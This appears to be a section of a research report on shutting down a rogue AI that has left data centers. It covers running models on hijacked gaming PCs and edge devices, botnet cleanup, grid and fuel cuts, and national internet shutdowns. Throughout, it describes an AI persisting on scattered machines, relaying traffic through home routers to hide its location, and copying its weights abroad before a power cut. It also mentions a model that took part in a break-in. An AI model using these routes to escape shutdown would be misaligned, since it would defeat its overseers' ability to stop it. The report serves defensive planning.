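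A data center that had to provide similar proofs could reopen even if a dormant copy still existed, because the copy could not run there unnoticed. The technique would need to work for very large models and against an AI trying to defeat it. It would also protect only the machines that took part, so a recovered copy could run on any other hardware with enough memory and computing power.

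## What could an AI still run on consumer and edge hardware?

An AI that lost its data centers could still run on consumer hardware, but usually only as a weaker model or at a much lower speed. A small model fits on one gaming PC. A large model needs either a workstation with an unusual amount of memory or many ordinary machines working together over the internet. Edge hardware (computing devices outside data centers) also includes phones, routers and cameras, most of which are too small to help much with a large model.

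To run a language model, a machine needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from that memory, limits how fast the model runs. The model generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each one the machine has to read all the weights that token uses. If each token requires reading 50 gigabytes and the memory delivers 100 gigabytes per second, the machine can generate at most two tokens per second for a single reply.

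### A small model on one device

A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed model with about 30 billion weights. In 2025, Epoch AI found that one of these cards, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. By August 2025, GPT-5 had scored 85%.

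If that lag still holds in December 2026, one gaming card will be able to run models roughly as capable as those the leading companies had between December 2025 and June 2026. A model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in, would then fit on a gaming card by about the middle of 2027. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI warns. Breaking into a company also takes many steps of consistent work, which a test of science questions does not measure.

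Larger open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The capability gap was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the largest open-weight models are far too big to run on one graphics card.

A rogue AI with a terabyte of weights could not simply move to a gaming PC. Compression can shrink the weights only so far, so the AI would have to start a different, smaller model and give it instructions. The smaller model would be less capable and might not pursue the same goals. A rogue AI that was already small would not have this problem.

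Much weaker devices can run very small models quickly. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion weights, produced 127 tokens per second on an Apple M2 chip and 33 on a Jetson, a small Nvidia board, with 8 gigabytes of memory. But a fast model isn't necessarily a capable one. Llama 3.1-8B, a 2024 model with eight times as many weights, got 26% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would get about 25%. Less than a year later, a DeepSeek model of about the same size got 61%, so the limits of small devices are not fixed.

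### A large model on a workstation

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, about 4%, for each token, according to Moonshot AI. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into parts and picks a few of them for each token. The machine still has to hold the whole model, because the next token may need different parts, but it reads much less of the model at each step.

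At four bits per weight, 104 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes. A workstation with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory that delivers 400 gigabytes per second could hold Kimi K3 and produce at most about eight tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The real speed would be lower, since this estimate counts only the time spent reading weights.

Older models were much less suited to this kind of machine. BLOOM, for example, uses all of its 176 billion weights for every token. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) estimated that a single GPU fetching those weights from ordinary memory would need more than five seconds per token, even on ideal hardware.

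Workstations with terabytes of memory are mostly in companies, universities and studios. An AI that depended on them would have few places to run, and many of those places would have IT staff who could check the machines after a public warning.

A group of ordinary office PCs can do a similar job. In *Cascadia*, Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam (2026) ran Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, on eleven Intel PCs connected by a local network, each with 64 gigabytes of memory and no separate graphics card. The system produced a single reply at about eight tokens per second, partly because it guessed upcoming tokens and checked the guesses while other work was under way. With two requests at once, it stopped guessing, and each reply slowed to 2.3 tokens per second.

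Long inputs were a bigger problem. With a prompt of 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, the PCs took 1 hour and 50 minutes to produce the first token. A prompt twice as long had produced nothing after six hours. Such delays would hold back an AI agent, which has to keep rereading a growing record of its own work. But much of the delay came from software that kept only one of each PC's sixteen processor cores busy, so better software could probably reduce it a lot.

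### A large model split over the internet

Holding 1 terabyte takes 32 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, and holding Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes 49. These are minimums, because each card also needs room for its working data.

The usual way to split a model across machines is to give each one a few of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Each machine does its part and sends the result to the next. The model needs each token to generate the one after it, so every token has to go through all the machines before the next can start.

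Suppose an AI is split across 30 machines, and each hop between them takes 50 milliseconds, including the hop from the last machine back to the first. Each token then takes at least 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 seconds, even if the machines compute instantly. A 500-word reply would take about 17 minutes, and a task that needed 100,000 tokens would take about 42 hours. To get below these times, the AI would need fewer machines or machines closer together, because faster graphics cards would not shorten the hops.

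Guessing ahead can reduce the delay. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass through the chain. If each pass produced three correct tokens, the average time per token would fall from 1.5 seconds to 0.5. But the extra guesses also increase the amount of data sent. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* that on links of 250 megabits per second, guessing reduced total output from 95 tokens per second to 75 when the system was handling 32 requests.

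The first machine in the chain can start another request as soon as it has passed one on, so handling many requests at once raises total output without making any one reply faster. On the eleven office PCs, total output rose from 8 tokens per second with one request to 60 with 88 simultaneous requests. Each of the 88 replies was generated at only about 0.7 tokens per second, after a typical wait of 35 seconds for the first token. An AI split this way could therefore write thousands of scam e-mails overnight, but it would struggle to respond in time to a defender who was changing passwords.

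### What the internet experiments achieved

Borzunov and colleagues showed early on, with a system called Petals, that a very large model could run on scattered machines. They ran BLOOM on 14 servers belonging to individuals and university labs in Europe and North America. In separate tests with ten gaming graphics cards and ten users, cutting the connection speed from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second slowed each user only from 1.17 tokens per second to 1.05. With the connection still at 100 megabits, raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 slowed each user to 0.34 tokens per second.

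More recent systems schedule the work better. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used seven gaming cards in separate data centers, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between machines. Its scheduler uses short chains of machines where possible, because an extra machine usually adds more communication time than it saves in computing. Chen and colleagues compressed the data passing between machines and sent it while the machines were computing, but the network was still the main bottleneck on slow links.

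| Experiment | Weights | Machines | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues, 2023 | 176 billion | 14 servers on two continents | 0.83 tokens per second for one reply |
| Tong and colleagues, 2025 | 32 billion | 7 gaming cards in separate data centers | About 0.4 requests completed per second |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 30 billion | 3 GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada | 108 tokens per second over 32 requests, or 3.4 each |
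| Berenbaum and colleagues, 2026 | 975 billion | 11 PCs on one local network | 8 tokens per second for one reply |

The speeds are not directly comparable because the models and hardware differ. The 975-billion-weight model ran on a local network, where delays are much shorter than over the internet. The largest model in the internet experiments was about one-sixteenth the size of Kimi K3. The people running these machines also wanted the experiments to work, whereas a rogue AI on hijacked computers would lose machines whenever their owners restarted them, used them to play games or removed its software.

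A model split across several machines can keep running when some of them fail. In a test with a smaller version of BLOOM, Borzunov and colleagues made 1 in 100 transfers between machines fail. A system that started over after each failure slowed from about 17 tokens per second to 0.18. Their system saved enough intermediate work to continue on a replacement machine, and slowed from 11.4 tokens per second to 3.4. This requires spare machines that hold the same layers. If the authorities removed every machine with a particular layer, the model would stop until another machine loaded that layer. Cutting the network would stop the model even if there were spares.

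### How many capable machines are there?

Valve, the company behind the Steam game store, surveys its users' computers. In 2025 roughly 1% of the surveyed machines had an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Valve reported 132 million monthly users for 2021, which suggests about 1.3 million of these cards. The estimate is rough because the survey is voluntary and the two figures come from different years. It probably undercounts capable machines, since it leaves out other cards with as much memory, Apple computers and PCs without Steam.

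Suppose a rogue AI took over 1% of those 1.3 million machines. It could run about 13,000 copies of a small model, one per card. Running Kimi K3 instead would take 65 cards per copy, allowing at most 200 copies, all very slow. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and an H100 is considerably faster than a gaming card, so the hijacked machines would give the AI well under 1% of OpenAI's computing power. That would be a big loss for an AI that had been running in data centers, but 13,000 copies could still do a lot of damage if the small model was competent at hacking.

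Gruetzemacher describes a similar possibility, a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers, consumer devices and other edge hardware. The swarm would be hard to remove because it is in so many places and keeps replacing the agents it loses.

### What botnets suggest about clearing scattered machines

Botnets are the best available evidence on how long such a cleanup might take. Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in late 2008, is a discouraging example. Before the worm appeared, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. The security company F-Secure estimated in January 2009 that almost nine million computers were infected. Defenders soon took control of the internet addresses the worm relied on for instructions.

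*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, long after the criminals had abandoned the botnet. If this count is roughly comparable to the earlier one, about nine in ten infections had disappeared. National centers set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference to the rate of decline.

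BADBOX 2.0 is a more recent botnet that runs on cheaper devices. In March 2025 the security company HUMAN reported that it had infected more than a million Android devices, mainly inexpensive TV boxes, tablets and projectors. Some came with the malware already installed. HUMAN and its partners cut more than 500,000 devices off from the criminals' servers. That July, Google sued the operators and put the number of infected devices at over 10 million. The totals come from different organizations, so the botnet may not have grown tenfold in four months, but it clearly survived the disruption.

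Cutting a device off from its controller does not remove the malware. If the malware is part of the software that came with the device, even a factory reset may not remove it, and the criminal operators could regain control if they found another way to reach the device. Emotet's operators returned in about ten months.

A rogue AI might be easier to clear than these botnets because owners would be more likely to notice it. Botnet malware is usually small and uses little computing power, so an owner may not notice it for years. A useful language model takes up many gigabytes and keeps the graphics card busy, which makes the PC hot, noisy and slow. But defenders disrupted all three botnets by targeting the servers or addresses that the infected machines contacted for orders. Copies of an AI that could each decide what to do next might not need orders, so there might be no central point to seize.

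### Why phones, routers and cameras matter less for running a model

Phones, routers and cameras vastly outnumber powerful gaming PCs, but adding more of them does not make up for how little memory each one has. If each router could spare 256 megabytes, holding Kimi K3 would take about 6,100 of them. If each step from one router to the next took 50 milliseconds, one token would take five minutes and a 500-word reply more than two days. In practice it would be even slower, because routers have very slow processors. Kimi K3 also has only 93 layers, so the routers would have to share the work within each layer, which takes much more communication than passing results down a chain.

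A recent phone can run a small model by itself. But running one all day would drain the battery and make the phone hot, and Apple and Google restrict what apps can do in the background.

These devices are more useful to an AI for storage. If each phone had 20 gigabytes to spare, 78 phones could hold one copy of Kimi K3 without running it. Routers and cameras usually have too little storage for that, but they are always on and can relay messages. An investigator who traced an attack to its apparent source might find a family's router while the AI was running somewhere else. Criminals already use hijacked home devices this way, including those in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet. Removing an AI from routers and cameras could therefore cut some of its communications and make it easier to find, even if it lost almost no computing power.

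### What device makers and internet providers could do

Automatic updates are probably the fastest way to reach many machines. Microsoft and Apple could send out a tool that finds and removes the AI's files, and Nvidia could do something similar through its graphics drivers. The machines best able to run a large model are also among the easiest to reach, since people who buy expensive gaming PCs tend to keep them connected and install new drivers. As with searches of cloud storage, the tool would miss altered files, and an AI with full control of a machine could try to block the update.

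Cheap devices are much harder to fix this way. Many manufacturers stop issuing updates after a few years, or never issue any. Google changed Android's built-in malware protection to block apps linked to BADBOX, but the infected devices ran versions of Android that Google had not certified and that lacked this protection. Replacing old routers and cameras may be the only dependable remedy.

Internet providers can help with devices that nobody updates by blocking known addresses, warning customers, and limiting an infected household's connection until someone cleans the device. To do this they have to recognize the AI's traffic, and a split model may not produce much of it. In the test on office PCs, each token required about 25 kilobytes of data at each hop, which at one token every 1.5 seconds is far less than a video call uses. Loading the weights is easier to notice, but 32 gigabytes is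 no more than a large game download. Providers would probably do better to look for the addresses of machines already known to be running the AI than for heavy traffic.

Governments could also limit sales of gaming cards and personal computers or require monitoring on some of them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists this option but gives it the lowest readiness rating, and expresses the hope that consumer computers could stay exempt unless advanced models had already spread. For an AI already on personal computers, it suggests research into cutting parts of the electrical grid, cyber weapons that could reach very large numbers of machines, and electromagnetic pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. It is unclear whether any of these would work, and electromagnetic pulse weapons would destroy many of the machines people needed for recovery.

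## How long do machines keep running when the grid is cut?

Cutting the grid, the network of power stations, lines and substations that supplies a region, would switch off most home computers immediately. Most data centers would keep running on batteries and diesel generators, and some now have their own power plants. To be sure of stopping a machine, someone has to cut its power inside the building, after the point where these sources meet.

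A utility can also disconnect one large customer without cutting power to its neighbors. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* describes a 2025 Texas law that lets the grid operator disconnect customers using more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under strain. A megawatt runs roughly 700 H100 chips with their cooling, so the law applies to sites with more than about 50,000 of them. But a site that loses its grid connection normally switches to its own power, and Thomas suggests that the law may have encouraged developers to build more on-site generation.

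### Batteries, generators and fuel deliveries

When the grid fails, batteries power a data center until its diesel generators start. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the batteries' running time as 5 to 10 minutes, or 15 at most. If the generators don't start by then, the site loses power.

After that, the limit is fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires every certified site to have at least 12 hours' worth. Many sites store enough for 48 or even 72 hours, according to the institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). After the war in Ukraine began, Equinix, a large data center company, told the Financial Times that it was prepared to run on diesel for up to a week, according to DCD's *Backup comes to the fore*. It did not expect to need more than a day.

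The 12-hour requirement assumes that the site is drawing all the power it was designed for. At half that load, the fuel lasts roughly twice as long. An operator short of diesel could therefore switch off some servers to keep others running, and AI servers would be obvious candidates because they use so much power. A rogue AI could lose machines this way even if nobody was looking for it, unless it was running in the account of a customer the operator wanted to protect.

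A site needs deliveries to keep running after its stored fuel runs out. A 500-megawatt site on diesel would burn about 3 million liters a day, or 100 large tankers. *Refueling Diesel*, published by Enchanted Rock, a company that sells an alternative to diesel, describes how hundreds of trucks at one site would need staging areas, security checks and constant crews. A government could easily stop that many trucks at the gate. But a single eight-chip server drawing 10 kilowatts needs only about 70 liters a day, so blocking deliveries would work well against the largest sites and poorly against a small server room.

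Fuel deliveries can also fail without any government order. In another report, the Uptime Institute (2026) warns that a major grid failure can delay refueling. Bisnow quotes an industry figure who had spoken to a Texas provider that went down when its generators failed and it couldn't get fuel. Water and microbes in old diesel can also clog filters and stop a generator. Still, fewer than half of the operators surveyed in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) had suffered an outage with a significant impact in the past three years. Power problems remained the leading cause.

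In July 2026 the US Department of Energy told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators during a heatwave, which left more grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Many operators can evidently leave the grid for a while on request.

Some of the largest AI sites have no backup generators or battery rooms. *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes one such site. Cutting the grid there would stop enough chips to run about 38,000 copies of an AI, at eight chips per copy. How much AI computing power a grid cut would stop therefore depends heavily on how many big sites follow this design.

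### AI sites that make their own power

Other developers are instead building gas plants next to their data centers, mainly because a grid connection can take years. In 2025, they announced nearly 57 gigawatts of on-site power in the United States, according to Thomas. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that only 2 gigawatts of such capacity were operating worldwide in March 2026, with about 114 planned.

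The operating share has grown quickly since. In mid-2026 Cleanview, the research firm that Thomas runs, counted about 2 gigawatts operating in the US and expected roughly 3 by the end of the year. By November its count had reached 4.9 gigawatts, with another 15.8 under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Many of the remaining projects may never be built. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) cites a count of 189 gigawatts planned for data center sites, but the person who compiled it said it was nearly impossible to guess which proposals were real.

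The 4.9 gigawatts already operating could run over 3 million H100 chips, about twice OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. The actual number is probably lower because operators keep some turbines in reserve. Even so, a large amount of AI compute would stay running through a blackout as long as gas kept arriving.

Gas plants can lose their fuel supply. A government could order the pipeline company to stop supplying a site, and some pipelines use electric compressors that might fail in a long blackout. In Texas in February 2021, generators failed, partly because of frozen equipment and a loss of fuel supply, and some customers lost power for four days. On-site plants also break down. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites reports that a Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, built by Crusoe for OpenAI, went offline for days at a time because of power and cooling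 problems.

A data center powered by gas turbines may keep running after its gas is cut off. When an off-grid data center in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours in July 2026, it ran on diesel. Colossus 1, the xAI data center in Memphis that began on mobile gas turbines, now also has a grid connection. Cutting power to such sites could require shutting off the gas and any grid connection, then waiting for the diesel to run out.

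### Masts, exchanges and homes

Mobile masts usually have batteries, and some have generators. Small transmitters in city streets may have neither, in which case they go off immediately. Telephone exchanges and the stations where undersea cables come ashore commonly have both. The stations at the two ends of a cable also power its amplifiers on the sea floor, and often one station can power the whole cable if the other fails.

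Internet exchange points, the places where many networks connect and pass traffic to one another, are often inside data centers and share their backup power. Shreedhar and colleagues simulated a failure that split Europe's grid into separate islands and left only the largest island with power. When every building had 12 hours of fuel, no exchange points went offline until the fuel ran out, and then 52% did. When half of the buildings had only batteries, a two-hour blackout took 26% of exchange points offline.

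The same simulation is a reason for caution about cutting power to one region. The failure started at the 5% of substations most central to the grid. These directly supplied only 0.1% of the exchange sites, and nearly all the damage came from the grid breaking up afterward. A planned disconnection would be more orderly, but the outage could still spread if operators misjudged the balance between supply and demand.

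Most homes have no backup power. A typical home battery holds about 13 kilowatt-hours, so a gaming PC drawing 700 watts would empty it in under 19 hours, or sooner if the fridge is also running. Solar panels can recharge the battery each day. Without a battery, most rooftop systems shut down when the grid fails, because power flowing back into the lines could injure repair crews. A generator runs for as long as the household can find fuel.

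If 2% of homes with gaming PCs had backup power, a grid cut would reduce an AI running on 13,000 of those PCs to about 260. A grid cut is therefore much more effective against hijacked home computers than against data centers.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 Central European Summer Time on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, summarizes the official investigation in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Voltage rose quickly, generators in Spain disconnected one after another, and gaps in voltage control let the problem grow. According to the slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 24 seconds passed between the first major loss of generation and the opening of the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that nearly 60 million people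 live in the affected area.

Internet traffic fell almost as suddenly. Belson, of the internet company Cloudflare, reported that Portugal's traffic dropped 60% in the first half hour and later fell to 93% below the previous week's level. Home broadband traffic at MEO, a large Portuguese operator, fell 92% in the first half hour, while its mobile traffic rose 133% as people turned to their phones. Mobile traffic began falling in the following hour.

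Mobile service lasted longer, but how much longer varied by operator. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used phone signal data to estimate the share of people who could not call, text or go online. Across Portugal, that share passed 10% within two hours and exceeded a third that evening.

| Portuguese operator | Highest share of users with no service |
|---|---|
| MEO | Just over 16% |
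| NOS | Nearly 30% |
| Vodafone | Almost 70%, about eight hours after the power failed |
| DIGI | More than 90%, within four hours |

Kehoe attributes the gap mainly to how many masts had batteries and how long those batteries lasted. All four operators switched off 5G equipment to save power.

The data centers did much better. Shreedhar and colleagues report that eight operators kept their Iberian sites running. The industry standard requires 12 hours of fuel, and Spain's grid was down for longer than that, so these sites either had more fuel or got power back locally before the whole grid returned.

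Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that during a national blackout, traffic at four large exchange points fell by 33% to 70% within minutes, then settled at about its usual overnight level. The routers and data centers at the core of the network kept working, so the drop probably came mostly from users who had lost power. The main failure came hours later, when diesel generators at one major data center began to fail. The partial outage at that data center disturbed global internet routing more than the blackout itself had.

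A rogue AI in a typical Spanish data center would probably have kept running and stayed connected to other countries while most people nearby could not get online. But the outage was an accident, and everyone involved wanted the data centers to keep running. A government trying to stop an AI could block their fuel supply.

Restoring the grid took much longer than losing it. Grid operators had to start with plants that can start without outside power, use them to supply small, separate sections of the grid called islands, and then join the islands together. Spain had eight of these islands by 15:30, after some failed attempts, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00, about 12 and 15½ hours after the collapse. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, said it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

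The official investigation focused on technical causes. Press reports at the time attributed at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout. Three of the dead were a family in Galicia, poisoned by carbon monoxide from a generator they had apparently been using to power breathing equipment. Early counts like this can miss people who died because an illness got worse, so the true toll may be higher.

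### Why power and a connection can come apart

A computer may have electricity but no internet because something else on the route has lost power. DIGI's customers had trouble for more than a day, well after the grid returned. Kehoe suspects that the operator's central system in Lisbon, which all its masts rely on, had failed. If so, even a mast with a full battery would have been little use. An AI in a data center with plenty of diesel could also lose its connection if its internet provider's equipment nearby ran out of power.

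Home routers commonly lost power while the fiber line to the house still worked. Many modern fiber networks have no powered equipment between the exchange and the house, so a household with a battery for its router can often get back online as long as the exchange has power.

Hohlfeld's team used amateur radio to distinguish power outages from internet outages. Operators need electricity to transmit but not the internet, and some were back on the air before network measurements showed a broad recovery.

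A government can't rely on a blackout to isolate a rogue AI, because the best-protected parts of the network are the ones that connect data centers.

### What a power cut achieves

When the grid is cut, homes lose power first, then mobile masts, and most data centers stop only when their backup fuel runs out. Data centers with their own gas plants may never stop. This is almost the opposite of the order a government would want, because the public would lose the means to call for help long before an AI in a well-supplied data center lost any compute.

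To exhaust 72 hours of fuel, a government would have to keep the grid off for more than four times as long as Spain's blackout and stop every fuel delivery. By then, the AI would have had ample warning. At 1 gigabit per second, it could send a 1-terabyte model abroad five times in just 12 hours, so cutting the power but not the network could make the problem worse.

The delay still has some value. Investigators would know that most surviving AI compute was at sites with backup power, which are fewer and easier to visit than all the computers in a country. Fuel deliveries might also help them find unregistered sites. If the AI was running mainly on home PCs, even a short blackout would interrupt nearly all of its work, although the copies could start again when the power returned.

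Seizing diesel or banning generators would make the cut more complete, but it would also endanger people, because hospitals, water plants and emergency call centers use the same kind of generators and may buy from the same fuel suppliers. The deaths in Galicia show that home generators are dangerous, but also why some families feel they can't do without one. Refusing fuel to named data centers while giving hospitals priority would do less harm, though it could still harm hospitals and emergency services if they keep records or run software in those data centers.

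### Disconnecting a site from its own supply

Cutting the power inside a building avoids most of these problems if investigators already know which building to enter. They need legal authority over the site and people who understand its electrical layout. They have to isolate the grid connection, the generators or gas plant, and the batteries, and prevent the automatic controls from switching any of them back on. Batteries they miss may keep the servers running for another 15 minutes, and a generator they miss could keep them running for days.

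The site's own engineers can shut off the power fastest. They can also cut it to a single room or row of servers and leave other customers' machines running. If the AI might have access to the building's control software, the engineers would need to work the switches by hand and check at the machines that the power is off. Someone would then have to guard the site, because a person who wanted the AI back could reconnect the power.

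Private power also makes it less clear who may order a shutdown. *Data Center Private Power* (Farney, 2026) reports that US utilities and regulators are still defining the boundary between private power and access to the grid. A utility can disconnect its own line to a site, but it has no obvious right to shut down a power plant that the data center owns. A government would do well to settle this in advance, and to have large AI sites install and practice using a manual disconnect that covers every power source.

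Sending engineers into ten large data centers is feasible, but sending them into a thousand small server rooms is much harder, and sending them into a million homes is hopeless. Cutting the grid is the only way to remove power from many of those machines at once, and the blackout would harm everyone else too.

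## Can a country cut its links to the rest of the internet?

Many governments can, and some do it several times a year, usually during protests, elections or national exams. In 2026 Iran kept most of its people off the global internet for 88 days. But even Iran left some connections working, mostly on purpose. Cutting a country's links doesn't switch off the computers inside it, so copies of a rogue AI there would keep running, and copies abroad would stay online.

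### How traffic crosses a border

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which belong to phone companies, cloud providers, universities and others. Each network uses a shared set of rules, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), to announce to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbors pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws an announcement, the others look for a different path to those addresses. If there is none, they cannot send traffic there.

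The domain name system (DNS) is a directory that turns names, such as a website's, into the numerical addresses that networks use. The root name servers, at the top of the system, point to the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com or .de. Two computers that already have each other's addresses can communicate without DNS.

Germany had a partial DNS failure on May 5, 2026. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) describes how a routine change of security keys at the .de registry produced invalid signatures, so servers that check signatures rejected every .de name. Pages failed to load and e-mail bounced. But the machines behind those names were still connected, and people could reach sites with other endings.

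Internet traffic travels mostly through fiber cables. Networks pass it to one another at internet exchange points or over private links. Neighboring countries connect by land cables, and undersea cables carry nearly all traffic between continents. To isolate itself completely, a country has to cut all its links to other countries or stop every network from using them.

### How a government orders a cut

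Governments usually cut internet access by ordering telecom companies to do it. Uganda's regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access from 18:00 on January 13, 2026, two days before a presidential election, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). Domestic traffic at Uganda's exchange point fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1.

A company can carry out such an order by withdrawing its routes, which makes its addresses unreachable from outside. Egypt became completely unreachable in January 2011 (Madory, 2026, *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*). The company can instead leave the routes up and discard the traffic when it arrives. This takes more sophisticated filtering but lets the government keep chosen people and services online.

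Either method is easier in a country with few gateways. Iran's state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries the vast majority of the country's foreign traffic, and a second gateway, IPM, mainly serves universities. *The Politics of Routing* (2016) cites Iran's rule that all networks connect through the national telecom company as an example of how policy can shape a country's network.

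The United States would find it much harder to cut its links. Many private companies own or lease capacity across its borders, and they connect to foreign networks in many buildings. The government would have to find all of these companies, order each one to disconnect and check that it had done so. Cutting the links would also disrupt other countries. *Nation-State Routing* (Karlin, Forrest and Rexford, 2009) found that the United States, Britain and Germany were central to international routing, while Iran and China had relatively little effect on it. The details have surely changed since 2009, but many countries still send traffic to one another through American and European networks.

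The table shows five recent cuts that Cloudflare has measured.

| Cut | How long it lasted | Traffic at its lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, October 2025 | About 26 hours | More than 90% below the previous week |
| Uganda, January 2026 | About 4 days, then partial service | Effectively zero |
| Iran, January 2026 | About 19 days, with brief returns | Effectively zero |
| Republic of Congo, March 2026 | About 60 hours | Near zero |
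| Iran, February to May 2026 | 88 days | Well under 1% of earlier levels |

### Iran's two shutdowns in 2026

The January shutdown came during nationwide protests, after some warning signs. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) collects reports of local outages from December 29, many near protests. At 11:42 UTC on January 8, TIC began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses. By Madory's figures, IPv6 carried less than 1% of the traffic entering Iran, so most people probably didn't notice.

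Iran's main cut began at 16:30 UTC (20:00 in Tehran). Traffic fell by nearly 90% in half an hour and was effectively zero by 18:45 UTC, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*. The cut took more than two hours even though the state has unusually central control.

TIC left most routes in place for IPv4, the older and much more heavily used format. IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, found that about 98% of Iran's IPv4 address space still had routes, but only about 3% responded to probes. A monitor that checked only routes would have shown Iran as online. In the 2019 shutdown, by contrast, the share of Iran's IPv4 blocks with routes fell from 85% to 55%, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026).

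Traffic recovered more steadily from January 27, but mostly for services on an approved list. A second shutdown began on February 28, within hours of the first US and Israeli airstrikes. Aceto and colleagues report that NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, put connectivity at about 4% of normal, and that the estimate fell to about 1% a day later.

Iran began restoring service on May 26. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka were probing Iranian addresses from five cities abroad, and they saw about 430 address blocks change state from all five cities within a span of about 18 hours, which suggests one central decision. But most people did not get normal service back at once. Cloudflare (2026) reported that traffic peaked that day at 40% of its highest level so far that year, with 91.6% of web requests coming from Tehran. Traffic later settled at about 59% of its level before the shutdown,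 according to Ohlsen.

### Who stayed online

Iran has spent more than a decade building a domestic network that can run without the outside world. In 2012, Madory and a colleague found that it used addresses that the public internet does not route, so outsiders could not connect to its devices. In a long shutdown, this network lets government and other essential services keep operating.

When the January shutdown began, the authorities cut Iran's international links and also disabled the domestic network, privileged SIM cards and landlines, according to Aceto and colleagues. The Internet Society noted that the websites of Iran's main news agencies had become unreachable. But a few people soon regained some access. Universities got several hours of service through IPM on January 9, and by January 13 Madory saw a daily pattern in the remaining traffic, which probably came from approved users.

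By the second shutdown, the government had a more developed system of exemptions. Officials and favored media figures had "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access, and mobile companies sold a service called "Pro Internet" to a limited group. In *Iran's Internet Blackout*, Madory (2026) found that the remaining traffic was orders of magnitude larger than in the first ten days of the January shutdown, and still growing. People also shared their access with others, which led to a crackdown (Madory, *Internet and Airstrikes*).

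A government fighting a rogue AI would want hospitals, banks and its own investigators to stay online, but a copy of the AI that could reach one of their machines might be able to communicate through it. The choice of exempt services matters too. Between Iran's two shutdowns, the approved list included ChatGPT and the code-sharing site GitHub. A government worried about an AI could make a much narrower list and allow only certain kinds of traffic to known addresses, but it would face pressure to widen the list as the shutdown went on.

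Such a list is possible only if routes stay up. According to Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026), withdrawing all routes would have left the authorities unable to grant access to specific people and organizations. So Egypt's method is probably better for stopping an AI quickly, and Iran's for a cut that has to last for weeks.

### Why a cut is hard to check

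Some services that seemed to survive Iran's second shutdown had never depended on the state gateway. About 98% of the network paths to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, bypassed Iran's gateways, because the company serves foreign visitors mainly from sites abroad. SabaIdea, which runs Iranian video services, had 15 address blocks, five of which were also reachable through a British-based company. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also found several networks that location databases placed in Iran but that did not connect through the country.

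Investigators looking for an AI could make the same mistake. An address that appears to be in their own country may belong to a machine abroad, which would stay online after a national cut. They might then search the border for a leak that did not exist.

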